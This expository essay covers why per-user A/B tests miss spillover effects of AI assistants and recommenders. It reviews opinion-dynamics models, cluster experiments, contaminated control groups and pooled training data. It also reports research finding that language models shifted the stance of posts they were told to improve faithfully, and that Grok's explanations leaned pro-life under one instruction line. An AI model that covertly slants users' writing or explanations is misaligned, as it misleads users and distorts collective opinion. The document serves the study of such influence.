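The test measured the direct effect, which is the difference between treated and untreated people within the same partly treated population. The total effect is the difference between a population in which everyone is exposed and the same population in which nobody is. Here the direct effect is 1 point and the total effect is 5. They differ because one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, which is called interference.

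A larger test doesn't help, because even with a million people the company would only get a very precise estimate of 1. Changing the treated share doesn't help either, because social influence moves both groups equally. The usual test leaves spillover out from the start. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (Guo, Lee and Toulis, 2025) models each person's outcome as a baseline plus a direct effect plus spillover from other people's treatment, and its basic test sets the spillover to zero.

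The total effect also takes time to appear. If everyone starts using the assistant at once, opinion first moves 1 point. People's reactions to that shift add 0.8 points, their reactions to the added change add 0.64, and so on. After three rounds the total is 2.44 points, about half of the final 5. If people instead reacted against their friends' changes, the per-user test would overstate the total effect. With a factor of −0.5 instead of 0.8, the direct effect would still be 1 point, but the total would be only 0.67.

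Researchers use "total" in two ways. *Estimating Causal Effects in Networks with Cluster-Based Bandits* (Faruk, Sulskis and Zheleva, 2022) uses it to compare a world where everyone is treated with one where nobody is, which is also the meaning here. In vaccine research, the total effect usually compares treated people in a partly treated group with people in an untreated group, which would be 3 points in the example with half the population treated.

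### Bias in edited posts

The figure of 0.8 is invented. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies AI that edits or explains what people write to one another, a case where part of the process can be measured. LinkedIn, for example, offered a tool for improving posts, which it withdrew after more than two years.

The researchers gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. They told the models to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post while preserving the author's voice and meaning. To score the opinion in a text, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic. Each classifier compared the text with typical texts for and against, and scored it from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The final score was an average that gave more weight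 to the more accurate classifiers. The bias of an edit was the edited post's score minus the original's.

Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted the stance of the posts it improved by more than chance would explain on every topic, and towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models gave broadly similar results, though in a few cases the bias was not significant. Since the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, part of the bias may be a general tendency towards positive wording. The classifiers could also have misclassified changes of style as changes of opinion, and Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest involving human participants to reduce such errors.

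The researchers also asked the models for their opinions, which correlated only moderately with the bias in their edits (0.41). The models' answers were favourable to atheism, for example, but their edits tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it. An auditor who only asked a model for its views could therefore be wrong about which way its edits lean.

### How a network can amplify the bias

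To estimate what such edits might do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person i updates her opinion x by the rule

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)·Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ·yⱼ(t).

Here xᵢ(0) is her original opinion, and λᵢ is her stubbornness, the weight she always gives to that opinion. The rest of the weight goes to other people's posts. Wᵢⱼ is the share of her attention that goes to person j, and yⱼ(t) is the opinion j's post expresses after the AI edits it. Without editing, yⱼ equals xⱼ, and the rule is the one Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990. Other researchers have since tested that version in experiments with people.

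For their proofs, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that the AI edits everyone's posts and pulls each one towards the same point, ν:

y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν.

If m is 0.9, an edit moves a post a tenth of the way to ν. The one-off bias, B, is the average change from editing everyone's original opinions once, so

B = (1 − m)(ν − average original opinion).

Suppose everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. Without the AI, the average opinion would then stay where it started. With the AI, the average post reflects a fraction m of any shift that has already happened, plus the one-off bias. People give posts a weight of 1 − λ, so the long-run shift S satisfies

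S = (1 − λ)(m·S + B).

Solving for S gives

S = B × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)),

which is an equivalent form of the result in the paper. The long-run shift exceeds the one-off bias if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. This happens when people are not very stubborn and the edits are light enough to let most of an earlier shift through.

With a stubbornness of 0.3 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. The table applies the formula to a 100-point scale where average opinion starts at 40 and the AI pulls posts towards 80.

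| Stubbornness | m | One-off bias | Multiplier | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4 | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 4 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.1 | 21.5 |

Heavier editing has a smaller multiplier because it replaces more of what people would otherwise have passed on. It still causes the largest shift in the table because each edit changes more.

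A per-user test could miss this influence almost completely. In the model, an edit changes what the author's friends read but not what the author thinks. If a platform gave the editing tool to a random half of its users and compared their opinions with the other half's, both halves would read the same mixture of edited and unedited posts, so their opinions would shift together. The direct effect would be close to zero, even though the total effect would not. Real authors may also be influenced by their own edited posts, as earlier experiments with biased writing assistants found. A test that detected this would still miss the effect on readers.

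### What the simulations found

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated the process on part of Twitter's follower network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. They replaced the straight-line formula for edits with curves estimated from Gemma's edits. A random share of users had every post edited, and the rest had none edited. They drew each user's stubbornness and original opinion at random and ran the simulation for 100 steps.

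Average opinion on abortion started out opposed and became more favourable as the AI edited more users' posts. When it edited the posts of 60% of users, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Shifts were larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. Results were similar for Facebook and Google Plus networks.

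This amplification is simulated, and nobody has observed it on a real platform. The edits and the follower network are real, but the researchers chose the users' opinions and assumed a rule for how those opinions change. The multiplier depends heavily on that rule. In the straight-line version, a multiplier of 8.9 requires stubbornness of about 0.1 or lower, whatever the value of m. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that measuring the effect would require a large study of users on a real platform.

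### Explanations of posts on X

A platform can also influence readers by explaining a post instead of editing it. X has an "Explain this post" button that gets context from Grok, xAI's language model. X has published the instructions it gives the model, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature through xAI's developer interface. They requested five explanations for each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Each explanation had three claims, for a total of 1,170. Another language model classified each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

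For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval of 9 to 38.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The only one that significantly affected the bias was the instruction to offer "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives. Including it raised the difference in support by about 20 points, and without it there was no significant bias. This is good evidence that a single line of instructions can bias what millions of readers might see, although the posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic.

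The audit measured explanations and did not test whether they changed anyone's mind. The bias also ran in the opposite direction from Gemma's edits, which moved posts on abortion towards "in favour". If people in the same network used both systems, the two influences would partly cancel. A multiplier calculated for one system alone doesn't account for this.

### Thresholds in simulated populations

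In the models described so far, a small influence has a small effect. If influence has a threshold, a small test may find nothing even though a full launch would have a large effect. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a threshold. The researchers simulated 50-round online discussions among 200 "people", each played by a language model with a profile based on a real Reddit user. They added AI agents that always argued against the initial majority.

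In the discussion of abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did, and the effect grew with 80 and 160. The table shows the results with 80 agents on four topics.

| Topic | Side the agents argued for | Simulated people on that side without agents | With 80 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
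| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

A longer campaign also left a larger effect after it ended. When He and colleagues removed 80 agents after 10 rounds, opposition to abortion ended up 1 point above its level without agents, compared with 5.5 points when they removed them after 30 rounds.

The threshold may depend on how much of people's reading comes from the agents, and probably not on how many agents there are. In another simulation, a single agent joined 50 simulated people. The share of these people who ended up opposed to abortion was 10.4% when nobody could see the agent's posts and 42.9% when everybody could.

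A threshold in a population of language models may also say little about people. In earlier work, De Marzo, Castellano and García found that when a language model sees a list of its peers' opinions, its chance of adopting a given opinion follows the curve

P = ½[tanh(βg) + 1],

where g is that opinion's lead in the group and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of a group support the tax and 40% oppose it, so the lead is 0.2. With a β of 1.5, each member supports the tax in the next round with a probability of about 65%, and the majority grows. With a β of 0.8, the probability is 58%, and the majority shrinks. A population can therefore reach consensus only if β is above 1.

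For some models, β falls as the group grows, so consensus can form only up to a certain group size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that this limit arises because language models have trouble detecting a narrow majority in a long list. People rarely learn their friends' opinions by reading a list, so groups of people may have a different limit or none at all. The simulation by He and colleagues works differently, but its threshold could also depend on how the models process the posts they are shown.

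Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, are more cautious about what such simulations can establish. They simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, using three language models to play the participants. An AI that argued for or against a user's view had more influence when it had that user's profile. A neutral AI had more influence in groups of similar people, possibly because such groups would otherwise reinforce their existing views. Grisold and Schneider acknowledge that language models can flatten the differences within social groups, and they offer their results as hypotheses to test.

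### Spillover measured in people

Field experiments on influence between friends have mostly measured behaviour rather than opinion. On the day of the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook showed most of its adult American users a banner that encouraged them to vote and named friends who already had. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15 million users to public voting records. About 1% of users, chosen at random, saw neither the banner nor posts in their feed about friends who had used it.

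Seeing both raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. To measure spillover, the researchers counted how many of each person's close friends had been assigned the banner. People had about five close friends on average, defined by how often they interacted on Facebook. Each close friend assigned the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points. The researchers also reshuffled the assignments at random 1,000 times while keeping the friendships fixed. In 99% of the reshuffles, the estimate was between −0.09 and 0.07, so the 0.10-point effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

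Five close friends together therefore added about 0.5 points, about twice the direct effect of 0.24 points. A comparison of users with and without the messages would have measured only the direct effect, out of a total of about 0.74 points. Jones and colleagues estimate that the messages brought out 90,000 voters directly and another 180,000 through friends. The estimates for a similar experiment in 2010 were 60,000 directly and 280,000 through friends.

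The two-to-one ratio is uncertain. The 95% interval for the direct effect runs from 0.03 to 0.44 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 even if the spillover estimate were exact. Posts in the feed about friends' voting had no detectable spillover, which suggests that a message's form affects how far it spreads.

Influence can be stronger at home. *Social networks and voter turnout* describes an experiment by Nickerson in which canvassers spoke to one person in households with two registered voters. About 60% of the effect on that person passed to the other voter.

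Opinions may spread less easily than voting. In *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion*, Santoro, Assaf and colleagues (2021) studied 27 student organisations whose members already knew one another. Each student named three friends. Over ten rounds, each student read messages in favour of either government or private investment in space, saw those friends' latest survey answers and answered the survey again. The messages changed the opinions of the students who read them, but the researchers found no evidence that the effect spread to those students' friends. Only 248 students had complete data, so the study could easily have missed a small effect on friends. Seeing a friend's survey answer may also be less persuasive than hearing the friend argue for it.

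Influence may also stop after one step. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts had people play an online game in which they could contribute to a common fund, and planted players who always gave the maximum. According to *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, the planted players' partners gave more, but those partners' other partners did not. If influence in the small model stopped after one step, the total effect would be 1.8 points instead of 5.

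None of these experiments involved AI. They give some reason to expect a total effect larger than the direct one, especially for behaviour friends can see, but they don't support a multiplier as high as 8.9 for opinions.

### Contagion or similarity

It would be easier to look for spillover in records a company already has. Suppose an assistant's logs show that when one user becomes more favourable to the carbon tax, her friends tend to follow a month later. She may have influenced them, or they may have changed their views separately because they are similar people. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) prove in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that such records are generally not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

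"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have jumped first and inspired Ian. Or they may have become friends because they both like thrills, and each would have jumped anyway. Or the bridge may have been collapsing, which gave them both a reason to jump. Only in the first case would stopping Joey have made Ian less likely to jump.

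The proof relies on homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. Suppose concern about fuel prices affects both a person's friendships and her view of the tax, but nobody has recorded it. A friend's past opinion is evidence of the friend's concern and, because they are friends, of hers too. It therefore helps predict her later opinion even if they never discuss the tax. Adjusting for recorded traits and earlier opinions doesn't remove this connection.

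Other researchers had tried to solve the problem by studying one-way friendships, where Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian. If Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's, this seems to be evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence at all and found the same asymmetry. It can arise when people who are named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them.

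The opposite mistake is to attribute changes that spread between friends to people's own characteristics. In another of their simulations, people copied their friends, and a trait that had no effect on behaviour became a good predictor of it. A company that trains a model of natural drift on its user records could make this mistake.

Friends also share surroundings. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats this as a separate problem, since two people who did not become friends because they were alike may still read the same local newspaper.

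Without an experiment, researchers can separate contagion from similarity only if they record every trait that affects opinion, or every trait that affects friendship. One study that Shalizi and Thomas discuss adjusted for 46 characteristics of instant-messaging users and could still have missed an important one. Random assignment avoids this problem. In the Facebook experiment, chance decided which friends saw the banner, so among people with the same number of close friends, the number of those friends who saw it was not systematically related to hidden traits.

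### Randomising groups

The Facebook experiment could detect spillover because the researchers knew who was friends with whom. Another approach is to randomise whole groups. Suppose the people in the small model live in separate villages and influence only others in their own village. If everyone in some randomly chosen villages gets the assistant and nobody in the others does, opinion moves 5 points in the first set of villages and 0 in the second, so the total effect is 5 points.

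A two-stage design measures how the effect depends on the number of users. Researchers first randomly assign each village a share of people to treat, then randomly choose which people in the village to treat.

| Share of village treated | Treated people | Untreated people | Village average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 5 | – | 5 |

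The gap between treated and untreated people is 1 point in every mixed village. The spillover appears in the column for untreated people, whose opinions move further as more of their neighbours use the assistant. If influence had a threshold, the averages would stay near zero until a certain share of the village used the assistant, and then rise. A test at a single share could not show this.

A trial of health advice in Honduras used this design. Its protocol, *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change*, describes 176 villages, with the share of each village treated set at one of eight levels. The trial also compared choosing whom to treat at random with choosing them by a method based on the social network. The analysis in *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* assumes partial interference, meaning that people influence others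 in their own village but not in other villages.

*Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that researchers rarely carry out such trials. Another difficulty, according to *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention*, is that people's circles of contacts overlap and often cannot be divided into separate groups. An assistant's users are an extreme case, since they can have friends anywhere.

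Platforms therefore use algorithms to divide their users into clusters with many connections inside and few between them. Some influence still leaks out. Suppose that in the small model a fraction c of social influence comes from a person's own cluster and the rest from the whole population. The difference between treated and untreated clusters is then

1 / (1 − 0.8c).

The test measures the full 5 points with no leakage, 3.6 if 90% of influence stays within clusters, and only 1.7 if half does. Faruk and colleagues also mention that treated and untreated clusters may contain different kinds of people. One remedy is to pair similar clusters and treat one cluster in each pair.

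### The cost of clusters

Cluster experiments need far more participants because people in the same cluster tend to resemble one another. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between clusters rather than within them. With n people in each cluster, the effective sample size is the actual number of people divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

For clusters of 1,000 people and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. A test with a million people is therefore as precise as an ordinary test with about 91,000. Adding people to each cluster hardly helps, because at this correlation a cluster of any size counts for at most 100 independent people, so precision depends mainly on the number of clusters.

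Clustering makes it harder to detect an effect of a given size, but the effect may also be larger. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. In the small model without leakage, the effect in the cluster test is 5 points instead of 1, which reduces the required sample by a factor of 25 and more than offsets the elevenfold loss from clustering. The two designs need the same sample size when the cluster difference is about 3.3 times the direct effect. If spillover is weak, clustering sacrifices a lot of precision and captures little additional effect.

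Researchers can recover some precision by using data from before the experiment to predict each group's outcome and analysing only the difference from that prediction. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*. In their cluster experiment, a simple comparison after 28 days showed a 0.17% gain in user retention (95% interval −0.32% to 0.66%). The adjusted estimate was 0.12% (95% interval 0.001% to 0.24%). The adjustment reduced the variance by about 94%, as much as a sample 16 times larger would have.

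### One change tested both ways

Min and colleagues also tested one product change with both designs at once. The change was meant to make people share more videos, for example by reordering the friends shown in the sharing menu. For the cluster experiment, they divided about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters averaging 5,045 people each. The table shows the gain of the treated group over the control group.

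| Outcome | Users randomised | Clusters randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | +7.8% | +26.6% |
| People who shared at least once | +5.0% | +14.8% |
| People who sent at least one message | +1.9% | +5.0% |
| Retention over seven days | +0.05% | +0.13% |

The cluster experiment found an effect on the number of shares more than three times as large as the experiment that randomised users individually. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to spillover, because people who receive a video often send one back. In the individual experiment, many of those people were in the control group, which made the two groups more alike. The retention result is less clear, because the paper reports the smaller figure as statistically significant in its table but as not significant in its text.

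This is strong evidence that user-level tests can badly underestimate a social effect, but sharing is an unusually social activity and the experiment did not measure opinions. Even the cluster figure may be too low. About 90% of the shares between people in the experiment stayed within the same group, but that excludes shares with the many users outside the experiment. Across the platform, only 44.7% of shares stayed within a cluster. In the small model, if 44.7% of influence stayed within clusters, the test would measure about 1.6 of the 5 points. Clusters also cannot contain influence that passes through a shared recommender, which learns from both treated and untreated users.

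## Comparison groups that are influenced too

A shared recommender is one of several ways that influence can reach people whom a test treats as unaffected. Friends are another, and so are articles that people write with an assistant's help. If an assistant moves its users' opinions by E points and a share q of that shift also reaches the control group, the test reports

E − qE = (1 − q)E.

In the small model of social influence, users moved 3 points and non-users moved 2, so q was two-thirds. When q is 1, both groups move equally and the measured effect is zero, however large the shift.

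Contamination also makes the remaining difference harder to detect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The table applies this to the five-year test of the carbon-tax assistant, in which users move 26 points.

| Share of the effect that reaches the control group | Difference reported | Users needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 | 20 |
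| 50% | 13 | 77 |
| 90% | 2.6 | about 1,900 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

The share may also grow during the test. If the control group follows the same path as the users a year later, the difference between them reaches 5.2 points after a year and then stays there. An analyst might conclude that the influence had levelled off, even though both groups were still moving by 5.2 points a year.

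A feature can still affect people in a holdout group by changing what other people do. The Facebook users who have seen almost no adverts since 2013 still read posts by friends who see adverts. Nobody has shown that this matters in their case, but a holdout would be a weak control for an assistant that changes what people write, because its members would still read what the assistant's users write.

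### Rose on causes that reach everyone

Epidemiologists face a related problem when a whole population is exposed to the same cause of disease. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, imagined a population in which everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people there would find genetic differences but no difference in smoking, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Rose accepted that they would be right in one sense, since susceptibility alone would determine which smokers fell ill. But they would miss that smoking was the reason so many people fell ill.

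Rose therefore separated the causes of cases, which explain why one person rather than another falls ill, from the causes of incidence, which explain a population's rate of disease. In one of his real examples, the softness of drinking water had no visible relation to local death rates from heart disease and stroke in Scotland, where everyone's water is soft. Across the whole UK, where water varies much more, the correlation between water quality and these death rates had a magnitude of 0.67.

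He also compared the blood pressure of London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads. Individuals varied about as much in both groups, but the entire London distribution was higher. A researcher could fully explain why some Londoners had higher blood pressure than others and still not know why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

Even when exposure varies, a major cause may explain little of the variation between individuals. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's 2001 commentary on Rose's paper, gives figures from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers don't die of lung cancer. Yet 95% of the deaths were among smokers. Similarly, use of an assistant could explain 2% of the variation in people's opinions and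 still be responsible for most of a national shift.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Rose's argument applies most directly to AI influence when nearly everyone uses similar systems to a similar extent. If a whole country used the carbon-tax assistant equally often, a study of its users might find that views had changed most among younger people, or among people with little interest in politics. The study would show who was susceptible, but it would not identify the assistant as the cause of the change.

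The analogy is weaker for people who don't use the assistant. Non-smokers are a usable comparison group because, passive smoking aside, one person's smoking doesn't give another person lung cancer. But someone who never opens the assistant may still have heard its arguments from colleagues and read them in the newspaper. Finding people with less exposure therefore solves Rose's problem, but it may not give researchers an uninfluenced comparison group here.

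In another respect, researchers who study AI are better placed than epidemiologists, because a company can randomly withhold a feature from some users, while nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years. This holdout group creates the variation in exposure that Rose's imaginary population lacks, and it works as long as little of the feature's influence reaches the group.

Rose's remedy was to compare populations, or to follow one population over time. Marmot points out that researchers traditionally distrust such comparisons because of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of groups is true of their members. For example, a country with more smokers may have more lung cancer even if the smokers aren't the ones who get it. Opinions are also harder to compare than deaths. A death counts the same in Finland and Japan, but "strongly support" on a survey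 about the carbon tax may mean something different after the debate has changed over several years.

### Shared training data

Influence can reach a control group even if its members never meet anyone in the treated group. Suppose a platform tests a new recommender on some users and keeps training both the old and new versions on everyone's data. This contaminates the control group in four steps.

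1. The new version shows treated users more of a certain kind of content.
2. Some of them watch it, and the platform records this.
3. The platform retrains both versions on the combined records.
4. The old version, having learned that people like this content, recommends it to control users with similar tastes.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They looked for it in a test that assigned whole countries to one of two versions of a large recommender system. In the treated countries, about a quarter of the total, the system boosted recently published content. Control countries also watched more of the recent content during the test if their users had previously watched much the same content as users in treated countries. In the treated countries, this overlap made almost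 no difference.

The pattern is consistent with data from treated countries changing recommendations elsewhere. But it is a correlation, and countries with similar tastes might follow the same trends for other reasons. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing viewing before and during the test does not provide fully rigorous evidence.

### A campaign to get people to sleep

A field experiment shows how strongly a recommender can respond to a small amount of new data. In 2022, a short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use by promoting videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos higher for a random 10% of users. This changed only about 0.25% of the videos it recommended to them each day.

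In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report that treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and their overall use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% above the control group's. The researchers' explanation is that the videos revealed an interest in celebrity entertainment that the recommender had underestimated, so it then recommended more of the content that celebrity fans tend to watch. For example, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds rose by almost 4% of its previous level and stayed there for the next eight weeks.

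Two further findings support this explanation over the idea that the videos just advertised the platform. Recommendations increased more for categories more closely associated with celebrity content, while the increase in how readily people watched what they were offered did not follow this pattern. There was also no detectable change in viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control. Luo and colleagues say they can't fully exclude a general increase in people's attachment to the platform.

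Luo and colleagues also consider how the campaign could have affected the control group. The recommender trains on pooled data, so treated users' behaviour may have changed everyone's recommendations. Videos that became popular with treated users may also have ranked higher for others. Both effects would move control users in the same direction as treated users and shrink the measured difference, so Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds. They expect the leakage to be limited because few users were treated, the change was small, the platform updates its models in batches, and each user's feed depends mainly on their own history. This reasoning is plausible, but they inferred the direction of the bias rather than measuring it.

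### What a small test leaves out

Treating only 10% of users limits contamination of the control group, but it doesn't ensure that the test comes close to the effect of a full launch. Suppose half of the shift in a user's feed comes from her own data and half from the average of everyone's data. A full launch of some change would shift every feed by 1 point. If 10% of users get the change, the average user's data shifts by 0.1, which gives these results:

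| | Own data | Everyone's data | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated users | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Control users | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The test measures an effect of 0.5 instead of 1, even though the control group receives only a tenth of what everyone's data would contribute after a full launch. Most of the shortfall is in the treated group, because nine-tenths of the people whose data helps shape treated users' feeds have not had the change.

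Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define this kind of error formally. The bias at a given treated share is the effect the experiment measures minus the effect of replacing the old policy for everyone and letting users, content and training data adjust. It has two parts, one for each policy:

bias = (new policy in the test − new policy at full launch) − (old policy in the test − old policy everywhere).

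In the example, this is (0.55 − 1) − (0.05 − 0) = −0.5. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, argue that the bias usually favours the existing policy because that policy has shaped most of the data, the content and its creators' habits.

Zheng and Zhao describe a redesign of the thumbnails in a feed. Tests before two successive launches found no significant effect, but analyses afterwards found an improvement both times. One possible reason is that creators adapted their thumbnails to the new format only once many people could see it. Changes to ranking algorithms also did consistently better after launch than in tests. These cases are suggestive, but Zheng and Zhao publish no figures and do not explain how they separated the improvement after launch from the effects of other changes at the time.

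One of their suggestions is to raise the treated share in stages and see whether the measured effect grows. This would reveal effects that need a critical mass, such as a video going viral, but it would miss the error in the example because the difference between the groups is half a point at every share. Only the average over both groups would change, from 0.1 points when the platform treats 10% of users to 1 point when it treats them all.

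### When the bias runs the other way

Contamination can also make an effect look larger. In the formula (1 − q)E, this happens when q is negative, which means that the control group moves in the opposite direction. Suppose a platform boosts half its creators, and each gains ten views that would otherwise have gone to the other half. The measured gain is 20 views per creator, but boosting everyone would add no views if viewers have no more time to watch. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Price of Isolation* that this competition for viewers makes ordinary tests of changes for creators unreliable.

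Pooled training data can also harm only one group through *confounding*, which here means mistaking a difference between users for a difference between items. Suppose the new recommender has data on which users have free evenings and shows documentaries only to them, and these users click on most things. The old recommender lacks this information, so after training on the combined data it overestimates how popular documentaries are with everyone else and recommends them too widely. In a similar simulation, *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) found that the recommender with less information did worse for as long as the test ran, while the better-informed one was not harmed. A company would therefore overestimate the advantage of the better-informed version.

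In the theoretical model by Brennan and colleagues, a test can make a new algorithm look worse or better than it is. In the simplest case, a user's outcome depends on the algorithm that serves her plus the value of the data that all users generate, and both algorithms benefit equally from that data. Suppose a new algorithm lowers each user's outcome by 1 point because it tries out unfamiliar articles, but the resulting data raises everyone's outcome by 3 points after a full launch. The true effect is then +2. In a test with pooled data, both groups share the benefit of the data, so it cancels out and the measured effect is −1. If the old algorithm generated the better data, the test would make the new one look better than it is.

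*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves when such reversals happen for bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs and learn from the results. The paper measures performance by regret, the total payoff an algorithm loses by not always choosing the best option. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far, can get stuck on a poor one, so on average its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A good algorithm sometimes tries other options, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

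If the two algorithms share data, the greedy one learns from the other's exploration without having to explore. Its regret then stops growing while the exploring algorithm's regret continues to grow, so the worse algorithm wins the test. The measured difference is also the wrong size, because it grows with log T while the true difference grows with T. However, if the worse algorithm's flaw is that it explores too much, the test still picks the better one when they share data. Li and colleagues recommend watching overall performance as the company moves more users to the apparent winner. If performance falls, the test may have picked the wrong algorithm.

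These results concern payoffs rather than opinions, but we can infer fairly directly that a test of two assistants could go wrong in the same way. If one version tried many phrasings and found the most persuasive one, and both versions were trained on the combined conversations, the second version would learn that phrasing too. The test might then show no difference in influence between them, even if the second version would never have discovered the phrasing alone.

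### The cost of keeping groups apart

The obvious remedy is to train each version only on its own group's data, but this leaves both versions with less data. Brennan and colleagues show that having less data may harm one version more than the other, which creates a new bias.

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between sharing and separating models' training data in online advertising, where a model chooses an advert, bids for the space and learns only from the auctions it wins. Its filter keeps a record from the competing model only if the model in training would have ranked the same advert highly and would not have bid much less for it. Two adjustable limits determine how much disagreement the filter accepts, and the best limits varied with the setting. In a live test, filtered training kept business measures such as click rates closer to those of an uncontaminated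 reference model than full sharing or full separation did. The filter would be an incomplete safeguard against influence on people, because it checks whether the models agree, not whether earlier exposure has changed the user who clicked.

Even with separate training data, both groups still choose from the same content. A stricter design divides creators as well as viewers, so that treated viewers see only the work of treated creators. Shen and colleagues ran this design without any treatment at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, to measure how restricting the pool of creators affects viewing. With the share of viewers held at 10%, cutting the share of creators available to them from 70% to 10% reduced time spent viewing exploratory content, meaning new material from creators the viewer isn't connected to, by 12.3%. In a smaller test group with 2% of viewers and creators, it fell by 29.8%.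 Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

The loss occurs at least partly because a smaller catalogue contains fewer excellent matches for each viewer. Shen and colleagues prove that if exceptionally good matches are common enough (statistically, a heavy tail), the percentage loss depends on the share of the catalogue that remains, not on the platform's size, so a bigger company can't avoid the loss just by having more content. Even this design wouldn't stop the two groups of viewers from talking to each other outside the platform.

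### Shifted content and learned drift

The tests of influence on users described earlier draw their points of comparison from the same world in which the tested systems operate, so those points of comparison may already have been influenced too. This is an inference from how the tests work, and nobody appears to have measured how large the problem is in practice.

The random recommender used by Carroll and colleagues and the baseline feed used by Cen and colleagues both draw on content that other people write. Suppose people have begun to write with the carbon-tax assistant, and the average article or post has moved 6 points towards support. A platform's own selection adds another 4, so its feed is 10 points from where it would have been without AI. Both references already include the 6-point shift, so comparing the feed with either one gives a difference in content of 4 points. If the platform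 adds nothing, the difference is zero, even though its users read material that has shifted by 6 points.

For some purposes that is the right answer. A regulator who wants to know what a platform's selection adds shouldn't blame the platform for what its users' friends write. But selection and content can be hard to separate, because creators may adapt to whatever the platform promotes, as Zheng and Zhao suspect they did with the redesigned images. The auditor then draws her baseline partly from content that the platform's past selection has influenced, and a feed can pass the audit by resembling that baseline.

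A drift model can also absorb influence from its training data. Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained their user model on records of people who had used earlier recommenders. If those people saw varied content, the model could in principle learn which content changed their opinions and predict how they would have changed without it. If they all received the same slant, the records contain no such contrast, which is Rose's problem again. The model would learn that opinions rise by 0.1 points a week and predict the same rise without the slant.

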